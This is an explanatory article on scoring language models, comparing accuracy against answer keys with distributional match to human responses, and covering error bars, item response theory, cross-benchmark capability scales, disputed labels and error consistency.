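# Judging language models by accuracy or by their match to human response distributions

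## What does it mean to score a model by accuracy or by its match to human answers?

A language model assigns probabilities to what might come next in a text. Researchers compare models by giving them tests, which they can score in two ways. The usual score is accuracy, the share of questions on which the model gives the one correct answer listed in an answer key. Distributional evaluation instead measures how closely the model's answers match the recorded answers of a group of people, including unpopular and mistaken ones. The two methods agree on questions that nearly everyone gets right, but they can rank the same models in opposite orders on questions that divide people.

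### How a language model answers a question

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Given a prompt, it computes the probability of each token in the vocabulary coming next. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the response is complete. In the notation of *Unsupervised Evaluation of Multi-Turn Objective-Driven Interactions* (2025), the model supplies a conditional distribution over responses given a prompt, and a separate sampling strategy selects one response from it. Suppose a model puts probability 0.7 on "A" and 0.3 on "B". The program prints A every time if its sampling strategy is to take the most probable answer, but only about seven times in ten if it draws answers at random in proportion to their probabilities.

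Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text solely to predict the next token, which produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions, or into a reasoning model that works through a problem before it answers. Evaluators often have to treat base and post-trained models differently. In *SimBench*, a test of how well models predict the answers of groups of people, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) read the probabilities of the answer letters directly from base models. They asked post-trained models to state percentages instead, because these came closer to the human data than the letter probabilities did.

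### One item, two scores

An item is one question or task in a test, with any answer options. The gold label is the one answer that the test's key counts as correct. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. One item asks how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100, and offers 75, 76, 22 and 23. The gold label is 76. To mark an item, Hendrycks and colleagues read the model's probabilities for the letters A to D and took the most probable letter as its answer. A model that gives the right letter a probability of 0.40 and each of the others 0.20 therefore gets the same mark as one that gives the right letter 0.99. Mean accuracy is the share of items on which the model's answer matches the gold label.

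A response distribution is the share of people, or of a model's answers, that falls on each option. To compare two of them, one can use the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ |Pᵢ − Qᵢ|

Here P is the human distribution, Q is the model's, and i indexes the options. The result is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

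Suppose an item has two options, A and B, and A is the gold label. Of 100 people, 70 choose A and 30 choose B. One model always answers A, so its accuracy is 1 and its distance from the human responses is ½(|0.70 − 1| + |0.30 − 0|) = 0.30. Another model chooses A on 70 percent of its attempts and B on the rest, so its expected accuracy is 0.70 and its distance is 0. The two measures therefore rank the models in opposite order.

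On a different item, 98 people choose A and 2 choose B. The always-A model is again fully accurate, and its distance from the human distribution is only 0.02. A model that matched the human distribution exactly would have an expected accuracy of 0.98, so the choice of scoring method hardly matters for this item.

| Model's answers | Expected accuracy | Distance, 70/30 item | Distance, 98/2 item |
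|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| A on 98% of attempts | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| A on 70% of attempts | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| A on 50% of attempts | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| Always B | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.98 |

On the 70/30 item, the coin-flipping model is closer to the human answers (a distance of 0.20) than a model that always gives the correct answer, A (0.30). Hu and colleagues score a perfect match as 100 and a model that spreads its answers evenly over the options as 0. In the basic form of their formula, the always-A model would score 100 × (1 − 0.30/0.20), or −50, on this item.

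The always-A row follows a simple rule: if a model always gives the gold label, its distance from the human answers equals the share of people who chose something else, however many options there are. Over a whole test, a perfect scorer's mean distance therefore equals the average rate at which people depart from the key. That rate varies between datasets. It is small for *CIFAR-10*, a standard collection of small photographs for testing image classifiers. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that more than 80 percent of the CIFAR-10 test images have a label uncertainty below 0.1, so the single label captures most of what people answer. The rate was large when Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, put items from nine benchmarks to new participants, whose answers agreed with the gold label 69.7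 percent of the time on average.

The figure of 0.70 for the matching model holds only if the evaluator samples its answers. MMLU counts only the most probable option, so under its rule the same model answers A and gets full marks, and the two measures no longer conflict on this item. They conflict again when most people disagree with the gold label. If 30 people choose the gold label and 70 choose the other option, a model that matches them scores zero under the MMLU rule, and a model that is always right is 0.70 away from their distribution.

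Even when people broadly agree, the two methods give similar results only if people agree on the gold label. In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) took items whose gold labels rested on a few votes and collected 100 new answers to each. One item describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones and asks whether it follows that she is listening to music. The gold label was that it does, because three of the five original annotators said so. Of the 100 new annotators, 93 said that the description leaves the matter open, so the gold label seems to be wrong. A model that always gives this label is fully accurate on the item but 0.93 away from the distribution of the new answers.

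### The right answer and the usual answer

A normative question is about what the right answer is, while a descriptive question is about what people answer. Nie and colleagues make much the same distinction using the word "prescriptive". They argue that a single correct label suits an exam, which tests people on well-defined knowledge, but suits many language tasks badly, because the meaning of a sentence can change with context and background knowledge.

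The same item can be used for both kinds of scoring. If it asks how many whole numbers are in the list from 25 to 100, the normative answer is 76. The descriptive question is what share of people answer 75, which is the result of subtracting 25 from 100 and forgetting that both ends count. A pupil who wants homework checked needs a model that answers 76, but a teacher who wants to know in advance what mistakes a class will make needs one that can predict how many pupils will answer 75. A model that never makes this mistake is of little use to the teacher unless it can also predict it.

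For other items, only the descriptive question has a settled answer. One item that Hu and colleagues use describes a train that will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill two, and asks respondents what they would do. Researchers can count how many people say they would flip the switch, but people disagree about whether flipping it is morally right, so assigning a gold label would mean taking a side. Ying and colleagues conclude that for judgments of moral permissibility, social appropriateness or humour, evaluation against the human distribution is "not just informative but necessary". For theorem proving or protein structure prediction, they think reproducing human errors may do harm.

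That division is sound for the clear cases, but it does not sort items neatly by topic. Some ethical questions get nearly the same answer from everyone, so a gold label does little harm there. Some factual questions divide people in ways worth recording. Ying and colleagues give the example of The Dress, a photograph of a garment whose true colour anyone could check, but which people confidently saw in sharply different colours. A normative score for that item would show whether a model knows the colour of the dress, but it would not capture the disagreement that made the photograph interesting to vision researchers.

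A descriptive question also needs a specified population. Hu and colleagues describe a population for every item, such as US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. A model whose answers have the same distribution as those workers' answers may still answer very differently from pensioners in Lagos.

### Human-level and human-like

A model is "human-level" if it is at least as accurate as people, and "human-like" if its answers, errors, uncertainty and variation are similar to theirs. Ying and colleagues insist on this distinction and use "human-like" only for behaviour, since a system could produce human-like judgments by an internal process quite unlike ours.

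On the 70/30 item, human accuracy is 0.70. The always-A model is human-level but unlike the human sample, while the matching model is only just human-level but also human-like, as far as one item can show. Averages over several items can hide larger differences. If 98 percent of people are right on the easy item of a two-item test and 42 percent are right on the hard one, their mean accuracy is 0.70. A model that is right 42 percent of the time on the easy item and 98 percent of the time on the hard one has the same mean. It is human-level by any reading, yet its distance from the human answers is 0.56 on each two-option item.

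The score a model must reach to count as human-level is a choice. For MMLU, Hendrycks and colleagues found that unspecialised Mechanical Turk workers got 34.5 percent of the questions right, and they estimated expert accuracy at about 89.8 percent, partly by educated guess. A model at 60 percent is above the first group and well below the second. The human score can also come from combining several people's answers. In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) set the human score for GLUE, an earlier test collection, by asking five crowdworkers about each sampled item and, on most tasks, taking the majority vote. If five people answer the 70/30 item independently, each with a 0.70 chance of choosing A, their majority is right about 84 percent of the time. The majority vote gives a cleaner and more demanding baseline than any one of the five would, but it discards the disagreement that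 distributional evaluation is meant to measure.

### Where the two standards come from

The accuracy standard took its present form alongside collections of tests that reduce results on many tasks to one number. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined nine tasks in understanding English sentences, scored most of them by accuracy and averaged the results to rank systems on a public leaderboard. Nangia and Bowman put human performance on GLUE at 87.1 in May 2019, when the best model stood at 83.9. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a harder successor, reported that a model had reached 88.4 by early July. For one of its eight tasks, SuperGLUE kept only items on which annotators agreed more than 80 percent of the time. This is a sensible way to get reliable gold labels, but it also removes the items on which accuracy and match to human answers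 would differ. A model soon passed the human baseline on SuperGLUE too. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) lists the top model at 90.3 against a human baseline of 89.8, but cautions that a higher average does not mean a higher score on every task.

Later collections were broader. MMLU has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, many of them from practice material for real exams. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, answered 43.9 percent correctly. BIG-Bench gathered more than 200 tasks. Its best-known subset, BIG-Bench Hard, consists of 23 tasks on which no reported model had beaten the average human rater (*Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, 2023). Models later passed 90 percent on that subset, and *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) replaced each of its tasks with a harder one. In this tradition, the human score, if there is one, is mostly used as a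 level for models to exceed.

Cognitive scientists have used human answers differently. In a typical study of risky choice, the experimenter offers many people the same pair of gambles, say 3 dollars for certain or an 80 percent chance of 4 dollars, and records what share takes each. The experimenter doesn't mark the answers right or wrong. A theory does well if it predicts the shares, and a common measure of how far off it is is squared error. If 70 percent take the sure 3 dollars, a theory that predicted 60 percent has a squared error of 0.01, and a theory that predicted 100 percent has a squared error of 0.09.

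According to *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021), a 2015 competition was the first extensive contest between psychological theories and machine learning at this kind of prediction. In a later round, with 210 pairs of gambles to learn from, fairly generic machine learning models beat the psychological theories. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) supplied a far larger collection of 242,879 human judgments on 13,006 problems. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) uses 8,931 of these problems, with around 50 human choices for each, and treats the proportion choosing an option as the probability to predict.

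Comparing models with human answers suits language models because they already produce probabilities. Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, showed people pairs of sentences, asked which they would be more likely to encounter, and checked whether nine models gave that sentence the higher probability. The models did about equally well on randomly chosen pairs, but differed clearly on pairs picked because two models disagreed. GPT-2, the best of the nine overall, gave a much higher probability to "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him" than to "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand", while all ten people who saw the pair chose the sentence about rust. Golan and colleagues argue that the GLUE and SuperGLUE benchmarks cannot show which model best explains human language processing, because many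 of their tasks measure how useful a model is after further training for a particular job.

The idea entered mainstream machine learning because researchers began to keep every annotator's answer, where dataset builders had usually kept only the majority answer. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected and kept about 51 judgments for each of the 10,000 *CIFAR-10* test images. They reasoned that a classifier that mistakes a dog for a cat has probably learned more than one that mistakes it for a truck, although accuracy counts both as one error. Nie and colleagues did the same for language, and found no apparent correlation between a model's accuracy and its closeness to the human distribution. Thomas Griffiths co-wrote both the image study and the paper by Ying and colleagues, which asks for population-level human data in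 any benchmark that claims to test whether an AI system is human-like, but not in benchmarks where the goal is to do better than people.

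## What does mean accuracy over many questions establish?

Someone choosing a model to repair software usually wants the one that will be right most often, regardless of how much people's own attempts vary. Mean accuracy suits that purpose because evaluators can use it to predict performance beyond the test. If a model gets 800 of 1,000 items right, and the items are a fair sample of a larger population, evaluators can estimate how often it will be right on the rest and how far off that estimate is likely to be. Without that assumption about the sample, the result shows only that the model can answer those 800 items.

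### The margin of error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies standard sampling theory to language model tests. The items count as a random draw from a "super-population" of all the questions that the evaluators might have asked. If a model answers a share p of n independent items correctly, the standard error of that share is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

and the 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. For 80 percent correct on 1,000 items, the standard error is 1.26 percentage points and the interval runs from about 77.5 to 82.5 percent. If evaluators repeated the exercise with many fresh sets of 1,000 items, about 95 percent of their intervals would contain the model's accuracy on the whole population. With 100 items the margin is 7.8 points either way, and with 10,000 it is 0.8.

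The formula rests on the central limit theorem (CLT), which holds only approximately for small samples. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) accept the formula for benchmarks with thousands of items but show that it usually makes error bars far too narrow for small, specialised ones. In the extreme case, if a model answers all 30 questions on a test correctly, the formula gives a standard error of zero, although a model with a true accuracy of 90 percent would get a perfect score about once in 24 such tests.

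Chance affects both the choice of items and the model's answers to them. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls these effects data noise and prediction noise. Evaluators can reduce prediction noise by averaging several answers to each item. In Miller's example, the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the items. Averaging two answers per item instead of one cuts the variance of the score by a third, but no number of repetitions can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of items.

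Whether data noise matters depends on what the evaluator wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates benchmark accuracy (performance on the fixed items) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar items). Two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. When another language model marks the answers, the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions add further error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that ignoring this error made standard errors 53 to 70 percent too small in two applications.

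### Comparing two models on the same items

Suppose one model scores 80 percent and another 82 percent, each on 1,000 items. If each model had been tested on different items, the standard error of the difference would be 1.75 points, and the two-point gap could easily be due to chance.

If two models took the same test, the evaluator can compare them item by item. An unusually easy or hard set of items would have helped or hurt both models, so much of the luck in the choice of items cancels out. Suppose both were right on 780 items and both wrong on 160, while only the better model was right on 40 and only the weaker one on 20. The item-by-item comparison lowers the standard error of the difference to 0.77 points, and the 95% interval for the better model's lead runs from about 0.5 to 3.5 points.

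Most pairs of models disagree more often than these two. Across more than 100,000 pairs, Wang found that with one answer per item, the paired standard error is usually about as large as the standard error of a single model's score. Here that would be about 1.3 points, too large for a two-point lead to be convincing. Averaging several answers per item reduces the error considerably. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that without pairing, two typical models must differ by 11 points to be distinguishable at the usual 5 percent level. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and combining pairing with averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4.

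### Items that share a source

These calculations treat the items as independent, but in many benchmarks they are not. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage is likely to miss several questions about it. When Miller accounted for this in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error on DROP rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62.

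The effect can be larger still. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested a small mathematics model on problems that a program generates from templates. Scores on 100-problem tests had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, but 9.2 points when the problems came from 10 templates with 10 variants each. In the 10-template tests, the usual 95 percent confidence interval contained the model's score on the whole pool of problems only 51 percent of the time.

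Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance. It equals 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items per source and ρ is the correlation between items from the same source. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74, which gives a design effect of about 7.7 for ten variants per template, so 100 such problems provide roughly as much information as 13 independent ones. Dependence was much weaker on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software repair tasks from 12 Python projects. Differences between projects accounted for only about 3 percent of the variance in results. Scores on 40 tasks had a standard deviation of 7.1 points when the tasks came from anywhere in the set and 9.0 points when they came from two projects.

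### Item response theory: weighting the items

Mean accuracy gives every item the same weight. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, can weight them differently, but it still marks each answer against the gold label. In the two-parameter version that Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, use, the probability that a model answers an item correctly is

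P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly. Discrimination sets how quickly that chance changes with ability, so a correct answer to an item with low discrimination is weak evidence of ability. As ability rises from half a unit below the difficulty to half a unit above it, the chance goes from 27 to 73 percent if a is 2, but only from 47.5 to 52.5 percent if a is 0.2.

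To use the method, researchers first collect the right and wrong answers of many models and estimate the difficulty and discrimination of each item from them. They then give items to a new model and look for the ability that makes its answers most probable. Setting the derivative of the log-likelihood to zero gives

Σ aⱼuⱼ = Σ aⱼPⱼ(θ)

where uⱼ is 1 if the model got item j right and 0 if it didn't. The left side is the number of correct answers weighted by discrimination, and the right side is the weighted score one would expect at ability θ. Take three items of difficulty 0 with discriminations of 2, 1 and 0.5. A model that gets only the first right has an estimated ability of 0.19, and one that gets only the last right has −1.35, although both have an accuracy of one third.

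If all items discriminated equally, models that took the same items would rank the same by estimated ability as by accuracy. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) rejects that condition for language models and reports that discrimination varies about tenfold within each of eight safety benchmarks, where safe responses count as correct.

Hofmann and colleagues estimated item parameters from the answers of 102 models and then followed six other models through their training. They checked how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another that targets the same capability. The adaptive method in the last row of the table picks the most informative next item for the model's current estimated ability.

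| Average error in predicted rank | 10 items | 50 items | 100 items | 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, random items | 20.0 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 9.1 |
| Estimated ability, random items | 14.1 | 11.1 | 10.6 | 8.4 |
| Estimated ability, adaptive items | 10.1 | 8.8 | 8.7 | 8.3 |

The gain is large for short tests and small for long ones, so by this measure plain accuracy over 500 items does nearly as well as the more elaborate method. The adaptive test also largely avoided items with faulty labels, which tend to be poor at separating stronger models from weaker ones.

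Educational testers often have thousands of examinees, while model evaluators have far fewer models. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that item estimates from tens or hundreds of models can be much less precise. It also cautions that "ability" here means performance within one benchmark's domain and procedure. Hofmann and colleagues add that items none of the original models solved all get the same maximum difficulty, so the method cannot distinguish between them when a stronger model is tested.

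Questions that are hard for models are also not necessarily hard for people. NIST estimated how hard 22 models found the questions in GPQA-Diamond, an advanced science test, and the estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty labels that the question writers had assigned. Either people and models struggle with different questions, or the writers misjudged what people find hard.

### One scale for many benchmarks

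Models quickly outgrow individual benchmarks, and models from different years have often taken different tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, deal with this by applying a similar curve to whole benchmarks:

score(m, b) = σ(αᵦ(Cₘ − Dᵦ))

Cₘ is the capability of model m, Dᵦ is the difficulty of benchmark b, αᵦ is a slope and σ is the same S-shaped function as before. They fitted the curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

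A single number per model reproduces the benchmark scores fairly well. The average R² (the share of the variation in a benchmark's scores that the fitted curve accounts for) was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. But the errors are partly systematic. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the curve predicts on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. A model's number also depends on which benchmarks are included, since splitting one benchmark into two similar halves doubles its weight.

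The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the research group Epoch AI, is a running version of this scale. Epoch AI calls the work "just an early attempt", but the index already informs decisions about AI development. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses how laboratories could limit the pace of progress, and presents trends in the index alongside Anthropic's pretraining loss, a measure of how well a base model predicts text.

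A scale can fit scores well without measuring a capability. Psychologists say a measure has construct validity if it reflects the trait it is supposed to reflect. Kearns (2025) examined this in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, using the results of 4,395 models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard. Models that did well on one subtask tended to do well on the others, with an average rank correlation of 0.64. After Kearns controlled for model size, the correlation was still 0.48, so size explains only part of it.

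Kearns then compared ways of explaining the shared variation by a few underlying factors. In a standard linear analysis, one factor accounted for 72 percent of it. Kearns's "structured capabilities model" lets capabilities depend on model size, allows for measurement error in each subtask and uses an S-shaped curve. It attributed most of the shared variation to three factors, with 41, 36 and 14 percent. Its comparative fit index was 0.978, where 0.95 counts as excellent, and its fit was acceptable by another common index. The curve seems to be the main reason the dominant factor disappeared, because a version that kept the curve but ignored size gave almost the same split (41, 37 and 14 percent). Kearns, however, credits the new treatment of size.

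In a harder test, Kearns left out each subtask in turn, estimated capabilities from the other 18, and used them to predict the top fifth of the left-out subtask's scores. The mean squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for an existing method and 3.56 for model size alone. The advantage over the existing method was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70 percent of it came from a single subtask. The results suggest that other test scores are a better basis for prediction than model size, but they don't show which summary of those scores is best.

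### Predicting outcomes outside the test

Predicting one benchmark from others doesn't establish whether the scores matter outside benchmarking. Ho and colleagues compared their capability estimates with time horizons from the research organisation METR. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. The estimates predicted the logarithm of the time horizon with an R² of 0.85, against a median of 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. This is evidence that combining tests helps, but time horizons also come from marking tasks as successes or failures. Newer models also tend to do better on both measures, which would produce a correlation even if they had little else in common.

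People's ratings are a more independent outcome. In *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025) asked 2,104 annotators to rate on a seven-point scale whether they preferred conversations with Llama 2 models or with GPT-3.5. The prompts included requests for recipes, career advice and help with code. Average ratings in most areas correlated strongly with scores on 160 benchmarks and benchmark subsets. Ratings for safety and for resisting adversarial prompts correlated negatively with those scores, and ratings for language assistance and open question answering showed no correlation.

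The study had many annotators but only four models, all versions of Llama 2 that differed mainly in size. If larger versions are better at most things, nearly any two measures of quality will correlate across them. Even two unrelated rankings of four models agree completely one time in 24. Schaeffer and colleagues also predicted ratings from benchmark scores, but they caution against reading much into the result because they had about 150 predictors and only four models. Broader evidence would need models that differ in more than size. Hu and colleagues compared such models and found that those with higher scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, also tend to be better at predicting how a group's answers are distributed.

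### When a model can do better than people

In mathematics and programming, evaluators can often check an answer without knowing how people would respond. In those cases, there is no special reason to judge a model by the human response distribution. On a two-option item, once a model is more accurate than people, each further percentage point of accuracy moves its response distribution one point further from theirs, so it can get closer only by making more mistakes.

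Accuracy and match to human responses conflict most on unsolved problems. Before anyone has proved a theorem, nobody can supply a proof, so a model that matches people perfectly also fails. In software repair, a more everyday example, SWE-bench Verified counts a task as solved if the repaired program passes its tests, even if no programmer would have written the repair that way. Qiu used results from 129 systems that developers had submitted to this benchmark, the latest from September 2026. Comparing those systems required no sample of human repairs.

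A reliable checker also makes variation in a model's answers more useful. Programmers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. A model that succeeds on 20 percent of independent attempts has a 97 percent chance of at least one success in 16. If a program can pick out the correct attempt, the user benefits from the variety whether or not it resembles the variety among people.

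Sampling theory is less relevant when the goal is to solve a single important problem. Wang notes that data noise doesn't matter for solving specific open problems such as P versus NP, the question of whether every problem with quickly checkable solutions can also be solved quickly. A valid proof would settle that question whatever the model's average accuracy. But it wouldn't show how often the model could prove other theorems, which a mathematician choosing a research assistant might want to know.

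This argument for accuracy is sound when there is a standard of correctness independent of human opinion, but much weaker when the gold label is a majority vote. A model can outperform people on such items only by agreeing with the majority more often than individual people do, so human judgment is still the standard. The argument also gives no reason to ignore human errors when the task is to predict them.

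### From a score to a capability

The margin of error accounts for chance in which items are sampled, but benchmark builders rarely sample at random from the tasks users care about, and instead collect what is available. Another 1,000 tasks from the 12 Python projects in SWE-bench Verified would reduce the margin of error without showing how well a model repairs software in other languages. To infer a general capability, an evaluator needs a separate reason to think the items represent the work in question.

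The gold labels must also be right, the model must not have learned the test answers during training, and the test conditions must resemble those of use. Ho and colleagues point out that scores often depend heavily on the prompt, the software around the model and the amount of computation it may use, all of which can differ in practice.

Finally, success on the tested version of a problem has to carry over to other versions. Kearns cites studies in which paraphrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, shifted models' scores substantially. A teacher can usually assume that a pupil who solves an arithmetic problem could also solve it with different names, but an evaluator can't assume this about a language model.

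## What can a high accuracy score hide?

An evaluator who reads a score of 90 percent as a measure of ability assumes that the answer key is correct and that the items test the ability named in the benchmark's title. Even if both assumptions hold, the average doesn't show which items the model got wrong. Researchers have criticized accuracy on all three grounds, and some of their objections have good replies.

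### Labels that people disagree with

Ying and colleagues checked the answer keys of nine benchmarks against people's judgments. Seven were BIG-Bench tasks on subjects such as irony, dark humour and moral permissibility. The other two tested theory of mind, the ability to infer what other people believe and want. The researchers drew 30 items at random from each benchmark. They recruited 117 participants through Prolific, an online recruitment service, and collected 2,685 responses, about ten per item.

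Participants answered by setting a slider between 0 and 100. A yes/no item had one slider between the two answers, while most items with more options had a slider for each option. After each response, participants rated their confidence on a separate scale. Without this rating, a slider set at 60 could mean either that the person is sure a remark is mildly supportive or that they have little idea whether it is supportive.

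Ying and colleagues compared the responses with the key by checking which side of 50 a slider was on, or which option had the highest rating. For the social support task, which asks whether a remark is unsupportive, neutral or supportive, they divided a single slider into three equal bands.

| Task | Options | Agreement with label | Responses per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple ethical questions | 2 or 3 | 88% | 10 |
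| BigToM (theory of mind) | 2 | 82% | 9.5 |
| Irony identification | 2 | 73% | 9 |
| Fantasy reasoning | 2 | 73% | 7 |
| Dark humour detection | 2 | 73% | 22 |
| Moral permissibility | 2 | 72% | 11 |
| Social IQA (social situations) | 3 | 68% | 6 |
| Ambiguous stories (theory of mind) | 4 | 53% | 4 |
| Social support | 3 | 45% | 11 |

The 69.7 percent average given earlier comes from these rates. On social support, people agreed with the key less than half the time, at 45 percent, but they still beat chance, because guessing among three equal bands is right only a third of the time. Ying and colleagues describe the 45 percent as below chance, which they put at 50 percent.

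One item on social support uses the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art." The correct answer in the key is "unsupportive", but participants rated the remark's supportiveness at 69.4 out of 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 21.6. A model is marked correct on this item only if it gives an answer that most participants would reject.

In other cases, the labeled answer is defensible, but so are the alternatives. In one item, Jan searched the house because she was scared a robber could be there, and the question is why she did this. The options are "be safe", "was afraid of criminals" and "secure". Only the second counts as correct, but most participants rated all three as highly likely.

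Participants often reported high confidence in ratings near the middle of the scale, which suggests that they didn't choose the middle merely because they were unsure. On some irony items, ratings clustered at both ends of the scale, again with high confidence.

Ying and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that call for subjective judgment, so these figures don't estimate how often benchmark labels are wrong in general. Some of the disagreement may also come from participants' mistakes, particularly on BigToM, where the story often makes clear what a character believes. The scoring rule adds to the disagreement by treating a rating of 60 for a mildly supportive remark as neutral. The ambiguous stories have only four responses per item, which is too few to reveal much about any single item.

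A defender of accuracy could propose a better answer key, which would help where people agree with each other but disagree with the label. For example, a larger panel could correct the label on the remark about art, and an editor could rewrite the question about Jan. But when people are divided, any single label will misstate what many of them think.

Ying and colleagues therefore recommend that anyone who claims to measure human-like AI collect answers from an adequate sample of people and compare models with the whole distribution of those answers. They also recommend recording the degree and confidence of each person's judgment. The tasks, they say, should be based on a psychological theory of the ability being tested and be rich enough to draw out natural behaviour, including disagreement.

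Their example of weak theory is the Sally-Anne test, which asks whether a child understands that someone else can hold a false belief. Many AI benchmarks for theory of mind rely on it, although a review of the psychological literature found 220 tasks and measures for that ability. The test is also so well known that it probably appears in models' training text.

Ying and colleagues exempt tasks with a standard of correctness, such as theorem proving, so their objection is much weaker against accuracy in general. It still applies to the nine benchmarks, which grade judgments about irony or support as if they were answers to a sum.

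### Equal scores with different errors

Even if every label is right, two systems that each answer 80 of 100 items correctly may fail on different items. Each system's 20 wrong answers could fall on any of about 5 × 10²⁰ different sets of items. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) proposed error consistency as a measure of how far two systems fail on the same items.

The calculation uses only whether each system was right or wrong on each item. Observed agreement, c_obs, is the share of items on which both were right or both were wrong. If the systems' errors were independent, the expected agreement would be

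c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are their accuracies. Error consistency is Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement beyond chance:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

If two systems are each 80 percent accurate, the agreement expected by chance is 0.64 (both right) + 0.04 (both wrong) = 0.68. Kappa then depends on how many of their 20 errors per 100 items the systems share.

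| Items both get wrong, of 100 | Observed agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (identical errors) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| 4 (as expected by chance) | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| 0 (disjoint errors) | 0.60 | −0.25 |

Whether a model makes the same errors as people matters even to someone who cares only about correct answers. In a hypothetical clinic, a doctor and a model each give a yes/no diagnosis for the same 100 patients, and a specialist reviews the cases on which they disagree. The model's accuracy is 80 percent. If the doctor makes exactly the same errors, all 20 wrong diagnoses go unreviewed, but if the two never err on the same patient, the specialist reviews every error.

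*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) gives kappa a more concrete meaning. If one system copies the other's result on some share of the items and otherwise succeeds or fails independently at the same rate, kappa equals the share it copies. A kappa of 0.38 would correspond to copying on 38 percent of the items.

Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, measured error consistency in 45 vision models, so their numbers can't be carried over to text. The tasks came from Gestalt psychology, which studies how people organise what they see into wholes. In one task, the models had to name the object in each of 80 black silhouettes, choosing from 16 categories. In an earlier experiment, ten people averaged about 72 percent accuracy on the same task.

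Thirty-four of the models were more accurate than the people. Error consistency, measured by kappa, averaged 0.489 between two people. Only four of those 34 models were at least that consistent with the human panel, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest kappa. The median for the other 30 was 78 percent of the human average. Accuracy and error consistency ranked 37 percent of all model pairs in opposite order.

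Part of this gap may be arithmetic. Klein and colleagues point out that kappa can't be high when two accuracies are far apart. If a person is right on 70 percent of items and a model on 95 percent, kappa is at most 0.22, even if the person also misses every item the model misses. If the model is perfect and the person is not, kappa is zero. Athreya and Malladi argue that accuracy doesn't constrain kappa, which is too strong for models near the top of the scale. But they also found models that were as accurate as the four leaders but had lower kappas, which a difference in accuracy can't explain.

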